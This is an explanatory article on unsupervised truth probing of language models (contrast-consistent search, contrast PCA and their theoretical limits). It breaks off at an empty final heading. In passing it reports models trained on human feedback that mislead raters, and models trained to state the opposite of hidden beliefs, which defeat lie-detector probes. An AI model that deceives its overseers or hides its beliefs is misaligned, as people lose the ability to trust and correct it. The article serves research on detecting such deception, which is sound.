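# Identifying the truth direction in a language model without labels: consistency constraints, normalisation and ensembles of probes

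## How a probe can look for truth without labels

Unsupervised truth probing uses the numbers a language model computes internally to identify which statements the model represents as true. The methods are "unsupervised" because they learn without examples labelled "true" or "false". Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so whatever tracks truth inside the model should take opposite values on the two, and CCS searches for something that does. Other properties of a text can show the same behaviour, and much of the research since 2022 concerns how to tell them apart from truth.

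### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which often contains thousands of numbers. Each activation corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per number.

A direction is a line through that space, given by a vector θ with as many entries as an activation. The position of an activation x along the line is the dot product θ·x, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the results. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models often assume that a model stores a feature of the text, such as whether a review is favourable, along one such direction, so that favourable and unfavourable reviews fall towards opposite ends.

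A linear probe is a small classifier that uses only this position. It computes

p(x) = sigmoid(θ·x + b)

where b is a single number that shifts the cut-off point, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Activations far towards one end of the line get a p close to 1, and those far towards the other end get a p close to 0. Training the probe changes θ and b and leaves the language model as it was.

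Researchers usually find a truth direction by collecting statements that people have labelled true or false, then adjusting θ and b until the probe reproduces the labels. A simpler method, which *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) credits to Marks and Tegmark, subtracts the average activation over false statements from the average over true ones. It is unclear whether a single direction is enough. The same paper cites later work that needed a two-dimensional subspace to cover negated statements as well.

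In this literature, saying that a model "takes a statement to be true" means only that its activations contain information that separates such statements from the ones it takes to be false. This leaves open whether the model believes the statements in any richer sense.

### Why do without human labels

If the people who wrote the labels made systematic errors, the probe that fits the labels best will reproduce those errors. Burns and colleagues had a similar worry about the language models themselves. A model trained to imitate human text can pick up common misconceptions, and a model trained to earn high ratings can produce errors that the raters don't notice.

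*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for the second worry. People had three to ten minutes to judge answers a model gave before and after it was trained on human feedback (or, for programming, on an automatic stand-in for it). After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems.

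The time limit may explain part of that result, but experts also make mistakes without one. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine 308 cases that six benchmarks had counted, or seemed to count, as errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The physicists traced 194 of them to the benchmark (a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous question or a missing assumption), 95 to the grading software and 19 to the model. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research problems. They first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that those answers were right and the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors.

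In both physics studies, people could check the answer by looking again. The case for unsupervised methods is strongest where they cannot. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) approximated that situation with a small test in which five annotators saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the one the man wrote. They were right 60% of the time. The researchers also drew labels from the model without human supervision, by searching for a set of answers that were mutually predictable and logically consistent. Training on these labels gave 80% accuracy, as good as training on the correct labels. The researchers could measure this only because the bloggers had stated their gender. When nobody knows the answer to a question, this check is unavailable, and we need some other reason to trust a method.

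Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out a related advantage in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. An unsupervised probe does not rely on the model and the human labellers agreeing about what is true, so it could in principle reveal a disagreement.

### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

CCS starts from a list of questions that each have two mutually exclusive answers. The researcher writes out each question twice, once with each answer, to form a contrast pair. For example, "Are cats mammals?" is followed by "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other. Exactly one text in each pair is correct, but CCS doesn't require the researcher to identify which. The answers can be other words, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review.

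The researcher then runs the language model on both texts and records a chosen layer's activation at the last token of each: a⁺ for the "Yes" text and a⁻ for the "No" text.

Next comes normalisation. Let μ⁺ and σ⁺ be the mean and standard deviation of all the "Yes" activations in the dataset, calculated separately for each dimension, and μ⁻ and σ⁻ the same for the "No" activations. Then

x⁺ = (a⁺ − μ⁺) / σ⁺  and  x⁻ = (a⁻ − μ⁻) / σ⁻

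The mean is subtracted because the two texts in a pair always differ in an obvious way unrelated to truth, since one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A direction that recorded only the final word would give opposite values on every pair and look perfectly consistent. Subtracting each group's mean removes the constant gap between the groups, although *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent remaining difference need not be knowledge. The division matters less. The first version that Burns and colleagues posted, in December 2022, includes it, but a footnote says that only the mean subtraction is essential. Their revised version rescales by the average length of the vectors instead, and Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe subtracting the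 means alone.

The probe now turns x⁺ and x⁻ into two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ that the "No" text is true. Training adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss measures violations of negation consistency, the requirement that the two probabilities sum to one. A useless probe that outputs 0.5 for every text meets this requirement exactly. The confidence loss penalises such a probe, because that loss is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Used alone, however, the confidence loss is minimised by another useless probe, one that outputs 0 for every text. The two losses are both zero only when one text in the pair gets 1 and the other gets 0. A probe that outputs the same probability for every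 text has a total loss of at least 0.2, which it reaches when that probability is 0.4.

Training starts from a random θ, and different starting points can lead to different results. Burns and colleagues therefore trained ten probes and kept the one with the lowest loss, a choice that also needs no labels. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false output from language models, includes CCS with ten restarts and the same selection rule.

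After training there are two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", namely p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. They seldom agree exactly, so CCS averages them:

p(Yes) = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every p into 1 − p. On a pair that satisfies negation consistency exactly, this leaves both losses unchanged, so the training objective doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". This is called sign ambiguity. Burns and colleagues scored both readings on each test set and reported the better one, so accuracy in their study cannot fall below 50%. *OpenHalDet* uses its training labels in CCS only to decide which end means "true". In principle, combining statements can settle this without labels. If two statements land at opposite ends, one of them is false, so the combined statement "both are true" is also false, and the end where it lands is the false one.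 This works only if the model handles "and" reliably.

### One pair with numbers

Suppose activations have only two dimensions. The first mostly records which word ends the text, and the second tracks truth. The invented figures below are for the question "Are cats mammals?" and a probe with θ = (0, 1) and b = 0, which uses only the second dimension.

| | "Yes" text | "No" text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | (5.0, 2.0) | (−3.0, 1.25) |
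| Mean of its group | (4.0, 1.0) | (−4.0, 2.0) |
| Standard deviation of its group | (2.0, 0.5) | (2.0, 0.5) |
| Normalised activation | (0.5, 2.0) | (0.5, −1.5) |
| Probe output | 0.88 | 0.18 |

The consistency loss is (0.88 − 0.82)², or about 0.004. The confidence loss is 0.18², or about 0.033, for a total of 0.037. The combined answer is ½ (0.88 + 0.82) = 0.85, which means "Yes" if the high end of the probe's scale means "true".

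A probe on the first dimension, θ = (1, 0), has a high loss of about 0.45, because both texts have a normalised value of 0.5 and so both get a probability of 0.62. Without the subtraction, the raw values 5.0 and −3.0 would give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.05 and a loss of 0.004, far lower than the truth-tracking probe's. The unnormalised probe would answer "Yes" to nearly every question in the dataset, whatever the facts, and its low loss would not reveal the problem.

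### Contrast PCA, a simpler rival

The same paper offers a method that needs no loss function or random start. It takes the normalised contrast pairs and computes the difference within each, d = x⁺ − x⁻. The two texts in a pair differ little except that one is true and the other false, so truth should account for much of the difference. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the unit vector w along which the differences vary most, that is, the w with the largest average of (w·d)². The method sorts the questions into two groups by the sign of w·d. In the worked example d = (0, 3.5), which lies entirely along the second dimension.

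This method, also known as contrast PCA, is what Burns and colleagues call CRC-TPC (contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component). Like CCS, it doesn't determine which group is the "true" one. It also depends on scale, since a direction with large values has a large variance even if the model makes little use of it. Burns and colleagues therefore also try a variant that looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, regardless of the distance between them.

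### What the 2022 study found

Burns and colleagues presented their paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. They tested six models, all small by present standards. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 encode a text and then generate an answer, GPT-J predicts text one token at a time, and RoBERTa and DeBERTa only encode text. The ten datasets covered the sentiment of reviews (IMDB, Amazon), the topics of articles (AG News, DBpedia), inference from one passage to another (RTE, QNLI), causes and story endings (COPA, Story Cloze), yes-no questions about a text (BoolQ) and everyday physical reasoning (PIQA). They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 for COPA, with equal numbers of each answer, and used 60% for training and the rest for testing. They phrased each task in about nine ways and averaged the results.

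The main baseline was zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model the question directly and taking the answer it gives the higher probability. Because models often favour one answer word, the researchers also calibrated this baseline by moving the cut-off until each answer came out half the time. A supervised probe, trained on the correct labels, served as a ceiling. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

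| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Contrast PCA | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On the other five models, CCS beats calibrated prompting by an average of four points, or about two points without T5. CCS accuracy also varied less with the phrasing of the question, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting. The supervised probe reached almost 84% accuracy from the same activations, while CCS reached 71%.

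The researchers cared less about the size of CCS's lead than about whether it finds something other than the answer the model outputs. To test this, they put absurd questions and answers before each prompt, including one explaining that telescopes work by beams from the eye. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weak evidence that UnifiedQA gave answers it internally represented as false. The paper reports that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the prefix may simply have confused the model.

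Two other experiments are more persuasive. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, so it had not merely learned a quirk of one dataset's labels. With a version of DeBERTa and a prompt format that made the model's output uninformative, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy on Amazon reviews, compared with 71.6% for a baseline built from that output.

The paper attributes this success to truth having "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". The experiments do not test that claim directly. They show that the probes often agree with the labels on datasets that people can label well, but many things besides truth would also agree with those labels, including what a typical person would answer. The paper also says that the method can work only if the model is capable of judging the statement and actually does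 so while processing the text.

### If several directions pass

Many other features might also satisfy the consistency constraint, since Schouten and Bloem observe that any two-valued property should do so if the texts in a pair differ in it. Results can also vary with the probe's random starting point. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS on nine datasets with the model Llama-2-7B, using 30 starting points for each. On simple statements about cities, every run was about 99% accurate. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% depending only on the starting point. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), 70 of 100 CCS runs reached 90% accuracy on generic questions and the other 30 did not. Choosing the run with the lowest loss helps only if the probe that tracks truth has the lowest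 loss.

Contrast PCA does not depend on a starting point, but it can still find the wrong direction. When Schouten and Bloem took activations at the full stop that ends each statement about a city, the top component scored 51% at separating true statements from false ones, no better than guessing. The second component scored 97%, but the procedure returned the first. Without labels, nothing in the output would have revealed the mistake.

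## Why negation consistency does not single out truth

CCS assumes that little besides truth gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. Critics can claim that other probes have an equally low loss, that some of these probes are linear, and that training returns one of them, with each claim stronger than the last. Proofs settle whether such probes exist. Whether any of them are linear depends on the number of contrast pairs and dimensions. Only experiments can show which probe training returns.

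### Reversing the direction

The simplest rival to any probe is its own reversal, which turns every output p into 1 − p. The consistency loss stays the same, because

[(1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1]² = [p⁺ + p⁻ − 1]²

Reversing the probe can change the original confidence loss, because an output near 0 lowers that loss but an output near 1 does not. In the example about cats, reversal turns the outputs 0.88 and 0.18 into 0.12 and 0.82, and the confidence loss falls from 0.18² to 0.12². The probe whose high end means "false" therefore has a slightly lower CCS loss on this pair, only because 0.12 is closer to 0 than 0.18 is.

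Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, remove this quirk with a symmetrised version:

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)]²

Both probes now have a total loss of 0.018, and a probe and its reversal tie exactly on every dataset.

Farquhar and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues, use labels to choose which end of the probe means "true". Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, points out that this extracts one bit of information from the test labels. On 400 test questions, keeping the better of the two readings raises the average score of a probe that answers at random from 50% to about 52%, and a probe that is wrong 70% of the time counts as 70% accurate. Burns and colleagues chose the reading separately for each test set, so a probe whose high end meant "true" for film reviews and "false"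 for news topics would score well on both.

A few easy questions with known answers could determine a probe's sign, and conjunctions offer a way to do so without labels. Sign ambiguity would be a minor problem if a probe and its reversal were the only candidates.

### A zero-loss probe for any labelling

The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues says that there are far more. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, however arbitrary. Then some probe has a CCS loss of exactly zero and gives h(q) as its combined answer to every question q. To prove this, it is enough to write the probe down:

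p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

The two outputs sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The combined answer is ½ [h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q).

Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of four questions and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

| Question | Correct answer | Coin | p⁺ | p⁻ | CCS loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
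| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in Italy? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is seven an even number? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Do fish have gills? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe has zero loss but gets two of the four questions right, which is no better than guessing. Each of the 16 possible labellings of four questions has its own zero-loss probe, and only one of those labellings is correct. Burns and colleagues drew 600 training examples from most datasets, and 600 questions have about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possible labellings.

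A real CCS probe ends in a sigmoid, which never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so its loss can approach zero but never reach it. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001.

### Changing a probe's answers at no cost

Real probes are imperfect, and the second theorem shows that those that track truth need not have a lower loss than the others. For any probe p and any labelling g, some other probe p′ has exactly the same symmetrised loss as p and answers every question according to g.

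To construct p′, go through the questions one at a time. Where p already gives the answer g(q), leave its two outputs alone. Where it gives the other answer, replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. Farquhar and colleagues write this as a single formula,

p′ = p ⊕ (f ⊕ g), where a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

and f(q) is the yes-or-no answer that p gives. The operation ⊕ leaves a unchanged when b is 0 and turns it into 1 − a when b is 1.

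The proof needs two facts. Flipping both outputs of a pair leaves the symmetrised loss on that pair unchanged, by the same algebra as for a full reversal, so the total over all pairs is unchanged as well. Flipping also turns the combined answer from p(Yes) into

½ [(1 − p⁺) + p⁻] = 1 − p(Yes)

which lies on the other side of 0.5. Since p′ differs from p only on the questions where p disagreed with g, it now agrees with g everywhere. The published proof overlooks one case. If p⁺ and p⁻ are equal, the combined answer is exactly 0.5 and flipping does not move it. With real activations, exact ties almost never occur.

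A full reversal is the special case in which g disagrees with p on every question. It requires only changing the signs of θ and b, so it always gives another linear probe. Flipping the answers to only some questions may require a more complicated probe.

### When a linear probe can fit an arbitrary labelling

The main objection to the theorems is that the probes in their proofs work like lookup tables, with a separate entry for each question, whereas CCS trains a linear probe that has to produce all its answers from one θ and one b. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not show that such a probe can express the rival labellings, but some linear algebra shows when it can.

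Take N contrast pairs with d-dimensional activations. After the mean subtraction, the "Yes" activations add up to zero, and so do the "No" activations. Whatever θ is, its dot products therefore also sum to zero within each group:

Σ θ·xᵢ⁺ = 0 and Σ θ·xᵢ⁻ = 0

This excludes the two labellings that give every question the same answer. If a probe always answered "Yes", θ·xᵢ⁺ would be greater than θ·xᵢ⁻ for every pair, so the two sums could not both be zero. The same argument, with the inequality reversed, excludes always answering "No".

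Now take any other labelling, with k questions labelled 1 and N − k labelled 0, where neither number is zero. Choose a positive number c and give each question a target value:

tᵢ = c(N − k) if its label is 1, and tᵢ = −ck if its label is 0

The targets sum to zero, as they must. Set b = 0 and look for a θ that satisfies

θ·xᵢ⁺ = tᵢ and θ·xᵢ⁻ = −tᵢ for every pair

A probe with this θ reproduces the labelling. Its consistency loss is zero because sigmoid(t) + sigmoid(−t) = 1, and a large enough c makes its confidence loss arbitrarily small.

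It remains to check that such a θ exists. There are 2N equations, but the last one in each group follows from the others, because both sides sum to zero. That leaves 2(N − 1) equations in d unknowns. If the activations in those equations are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for every choice of targets. A d-dimensional space has room for at most d independent vectors, so the condition is

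2(N − 1) ≤ d, or N ≤ d/2 + 1

GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions, according to Roger, so a linear probe can fit any labelling that contains both answers on up to 2,049 pairs. UnifiedQA's have 1,024, which gives a limit of 513. With one phrasing of each question, Burns and colleagues' 600 training pairs fall below the limit for GPT-J and above it for UnifiedQA. But Burns and colleagues usually trained on all the phrasings of a dataset together, which makes about 5,400 pairs, more than the guarantee covers for either model.

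The limit is approximate. Above it, a linear probe can still fit some arbitrary labellings, because it only has to put each text on the correct side of the cut-off. Below it, training may not find a fit even if one exists. If the activations hardly vary along the directions the fit relies on, θ has to be very large, and CCS implementations often penalise large weights.

Roger found evidence that trained probes use some of this freedom. Their loss on new questions from the same dataset was sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than outputting 0.4 for every text. The probes often rated both texts in a pair as true, or both as false, but accuracy stayed high because the more confident of the two outputs was usually right. Removing the penalty on large weights made the loss on new questions much worse. Roger recommends more data or a stronger penalty.

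### What more data does not remove

More data helps rule out random labellings. N questions have 2^N possible labellings, but the number that a linear probe can produce from d-dimensional activations grows no faster than about N^d. Once N is much larger than d, a linear probe cannot produce almost any of the random labellings.

Suppose the model represents some property other than truth, and a direction v in its activations separates the two texts in every pair by that property. A probe along v then has a low loss however many pairs there are.

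Not every represented feature is a rival of this kind. The property "the question is about an animal", for example, has the same value for both texts in a pair, so a probe that depends only on this property gives them the same output, and CCS penalises it. The probe in the first theorem instead tracks whether the answer word matches the property, giving a high output to "Yes" after a question about an animal and to "No" after any other question.

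If the model stores the topic along one direction and the answer word along another, but nothing that combines them, the probe's value before the sigmoid is the topic's contribution plus the answer word's contribution plus b. The values for the two matching combinations (animal with "Yes" and other with "No") therefore have the same sum as the values for the two mismatched ones (animal with "No" and other with "Yes"). This means no linear probe can make both matching values positive and both mismatched values negative.

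With enough data, a feature other than truth can satisfy negation consistency only if the model computes whether the answer given matches some reference answer. For truth, the reference is the correct answer. But a model might also compute whether the answer matches what most people would say, or an opinion stated earlier in the text. When Farquhar and colleagues inserted such opinions into prompts, CCS probes often detected whether the answer matched the opinion.

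Burns and colleagues proposed that few other features in a language model are likely to be as consistent as truth. The theorems cannot refute this claim about what models represent, because they are about arbitrary labellings. They do show that the CCS loss gives no reason to believe it.

### A parallel result about disentangled representations

Farquhar and colleagues compare their findings to an older result in machine learning. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied methods for describing data, such as images, with a few numbers that each track one underlying factor, such as an object's position or colour. They proved that no method is guaranteed to find such a description from unlabelled data alone.

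The idea is easiest to see with two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The factors u₁ and u₂ are also independent and have the same distribution as z₁ and z₂, so either pair can generate the same images equally often. But changing z₁ alone changes both u₁ and u₂. The images don't determine which pair is the real one, so any description learned from them alone must mix up the factors of at least one pair. For independent factors with other distributions, the proof converts each factor to a normal distribution, applies a rotation or reflection that mixes them all, and converts back. There are infinitely many ways to do this mixing, so infinitely many alternative sets of factors could generate the same images.

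This theorem is stronger in one respect than those about CCS. The rival explanations imply the same data distribution, so no unsupervised method can separate them without further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues' proofs cover only one loss function, and a different loss might exclude some of the labellings that CCS allows.

Locatello and colleagues leave open that the task can be done, but conclude that success depends on inductive biases that suit the data. These biases are built-in preferences among solutions that fit equally well. When they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, the random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method. They also found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

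### Common belief passes the same test

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) argues from probability theory that coherence cannot guarantee that a probe tracks truth. The probabilities of any claim and its negation sum to one. This holds for "x is true", and also for "x is true and commonly believed", whose negation is "x is false or not commonly believed". A probe could therefore obey the laws of probability while tracking something narrower than truth.

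The example doesn't quite fit CCS, which applies the same probe to x and to its negation. Suppose x is true but most people believe its negation. Then neither statement is "true and commonly believed", because x is not commonly believed and its negation is false. A probe for this property would output 0 for both statements, so its consistency loss for this pair would be 1.

Another of Levinstein and Herrmann's examples does show that a probe can satisfy negation consistency without tracking truth. If x is true but most people believe its negation, a probe for "believed by most people" would output 0 for x and 1 for the negation, giving a loss of zero and the wrong answer. The probe satisfies the constraint whenever most people believe exactly one of the two statements. It differs from truth where people are commonly mistaken, which is where an unsupervised method would be most useful. Levinstein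 and Herrmann add that checking all the axioms of probability would exclude some properties but not come close to isolating truth.

They also warn against reading CCS outputs as the model's confidence. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 for a pair has a loss of 0.16. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 reduce this to 0.0001, so training pushes outputs towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model is.

Labels do not fully solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained supervised probes on LLaMA-30B, using affirmative statements about topics such as animals and companies. The probes were 81–83% accurate on affirmative statements about science, but only 37–41% accurate on negated ones. Adding the affirmative science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements only to 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this happens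 because people can confidently label only certain kinds of statement, and for those statements truth coincides with properties such as "true and easy to verify online".

Supervised probes have since improved. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements generalised well to logical transformations of them, but concedes that the probes may not measure truth itself. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes. All four worked better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie. But both probes did much worse on 13 models that Cooney had trained to hold hidden beliefs and state the opposite. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

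### Whether training finds a rival

Even if a rival labelling exists and is linear, training may never return it. Burns and colleagues found that CCS sometimes did well when trained on a single contrast pair, although results varied widely between datasets. One pair barely restricts a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so where CCS did well, either something other than the loss steered training towards truth, or a great many directions track truth.

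Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on LLaMA-30B, using simple sentences and their negations. The probes reached losses between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was only 50–57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned which sentences contained a negation, even though the researchers had normalised each group. At an earlier layer, the averages were 0.39 and 0.60, and the probe had found a different low-loss solution that was no better at distinguishing true sentences from false ones.

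These figures come from a nonlinear probe with a hidden layer of 100 units. As derived above, a linear probe could not have rated every affirmative sentence above its negation after mean subtraction. But Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes across the methods and settings they tried, so the hidden layer probably does not fully explain these figures.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that the probe CCS learns depends on inductive biases, which may come from the prompt, the training algorithm or the language model. They know of no robust argument that any of these biases favours truth. Based on their experiments, they suggest that CCS finds the most prominent feature in the activations.

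## Why the search returns the most salient feature

To test whether CCS finds the most prominent feature, researchers usually measure prominence as salience, the share of the variance in the activations that a feature accounts for. If activations change more when a text switches from English to French than when it switches from true to false, language is more salient than truth.

Contrast PCA selects for salience by design, because it returns the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. The CCS loss has no variance term, but minimising it favours much the same directions.

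### What the variance of the differences contains

For a direction θ of fixed length, let X = θ·x⁺ be the position of the "Yes" text in a pair and Y = θ·x⁻ the position of the "No" text. Contrast PCA maximises the variance of X − Y. For any two quantities,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

After the mean subtraction, X and Y both average zero, so this becomes

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

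where E is the average over all pairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* uses this formula to link contrast PCA to CCS, and Schouten and Bloem credit the decomposition to Belrose and colleagues. The part E[X²] + E[Y²] measures confidence. It is large when the texts lie far from zero, where the sigmoid gives outputs close to 0 or 1. The part −2E[XY] measures consistency, and is positive when the two texts in a pair tend to lie on opposite sides of zero.

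The table compares four invented directions. Along each one, half of the "Yes" texts lie on each side of zero. The last column gives the CCS loss with b = 0 and the symmetrised confidence loss.

| Positions of the two texts in a pair | Confidence part | Consistency part | Var(X − Y) | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite, at 3 and −3 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 0.002 |
| Opposite, at 1 and −1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.072 |
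| Unrelated, each at 3 or −3 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0.41 |
| Identical, both at 3 or both at −3 | 18 | −18 | 0 | 0.82 |

Both methods rank the widely spaced opposite positions first and the identical positions last. In the middle two rows, contrast PCA ranks the unrelated positions above the consistent ones at ±1, because a large spread can make up for a lack of consistency. CCS ranks them the other way round.

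Salience depends on the dataset as well as the model. If "Yes" is the correct answer to a fraction q of the questions, the mean subtraction leaves truth with 4q(1 − q) times the variance it would have in a balanced dataset. With 90% "Yes" answers that is 36%, and with 99% it is 4%. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that such an imbalance can harm CCS. But the formula doesn't fully explain the effect of imbalance. Canavan and colleagues trained CCS and contrast PCA on solutions to school maths problems. Compared with balanced data, both methods did worse when every solution was correct, as expected, but did as well or better when every solution was wrong.

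### Why a larger spread lowers the CCS loss

The top two rows of the table both have zero consistency loss, so they differ only in confidence loss. Positions of 3 and −3 give outputs of 0.953 and 0.047, for a confidence loss of 0.047², or about 0.002. Positions of 1 and −1 give 0.731 and 0.269, for a loss of about 0.072. If both probes have the same length, the direction along which the positions are more spread out has the lower loss.

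But CCS does not fix the length of θ. Tripling θ turns positions of ±1 into ±3, so either direction can reach any loss above zero if θ is long enough. In practice, θ starts short and training stops after a limited number of steps. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, started θ at a length of about one and trained for 1,000 steps. Some implementations also penalise large weights.

The random starting point matters too, as a small example shows. Suppose the activations contain two unrelated features, both perfectly consistent. The more salient feature places texts at ±3 along the first dimension, and the less salient one places them at ±1 along the second. For a probe θ = (θ₁, θ₂) with b = 0, the value before the sigmoid is

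±3θ₁ ± θ₂

On about half of the pairs, the two contributions have opposite signs and partly cancel, which brings the outputs closer to 0.5. These pairs have the highest loss. Small training steps reduce it by enlarging the bigger contribution and shrinking the other towards zero, so the probe ends up relying only on the feature whose contribution was larger at the start. This is the less salient feature only if θ₂ starts out more than three times as large as θ₁, which happens for about 20% of random starting directions.

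Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the 20% figure does not carry over to them. But the example shows how runs that differ only in their starting point can end up on entirely different features, with few runs in between. It also suggests a drawback of Burns and colleagues' rule of keeping the run with the lowest loss. In the example, that rule would nearly always choose the more salient feature, which helps only if that feature is truth.

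### Removing one loss at a time

In November 2025, Schouten and Bloem tested how much each CCS loss contributes, using activations from Llama-2-7B. They chose five datasets on which CCS works well and trained probes with both losses, the confidence loss alone, and the consistency loss alone. The figures are mean accuracies in per cent, with the standard deviation across random starts in brackets.

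| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 (0) | 100 (1) | 66 (11) |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 (0) | 96 (8) | 64 (13) |
| Cities | 99 (0) | 98 (4) | 70 (14) |
| Amazon reviews | 93 (0) | 94 (0) | 67 (9) |
| IMDb reviews | 87 (0) | 81 (9) | 60 (6) |

Negation consistency was the original motivation for CCS, but removing the consistency loss reduced performance by at most six points, while removing the confidence loss reduced it by 26 to 35.

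Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to exclude the useless probe that outputs 0.5 for every text, but the loss appears to do more than that. This probe arises when θ has zero length or points in a direction along which the activations do not vary. Schouten and Bloem ruled out both cases by fixing the length of θ at one and removing the directions without variation. Training with the consistency loss alone still reached only 58–74% accuracy.

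One explanation is that a probe can satisfy the consistency constraint along any direction in which the activations barely vary. If all the texts lie close to zero along a direction, every output is close to 0.5, so each pair sums to about one whatever the direction represents. High-dimensional activations contain many such directions, and the confidence loss steers the probe towards directions with high variance instead.

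Schouten and Bloem confirmed this by comparing the trained probes with the principal components of the activations, the directions along which the activations themselves vary most. On IMDb, probes trained only for consistency had almost no overlap with the first few components, and adding the confidence loss increased the overlap. Probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first component. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in Llama-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.)

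The confidence loss favours high-variance directions whether or not truth lies along one of them. This bias often helps, because researchers tend to build contrast pairs that make truth one of the most salient features, especially at the token that gives the answer. Schouten and Bloem argue that a better objective would measure consistency relative to the variance along each direction, and they developed an eigenvalue method to do so.

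Fry and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, had already tested a different loss, which balances the midpoint of each pair against the displacement between its two texts. At one setting of that balance, the probe's weights were very similar to those of the CCS probe, and at another there was tentative evidence of higher accuracy. The exact form of the CCS loss therefore does not seem essential.

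### Adding random words

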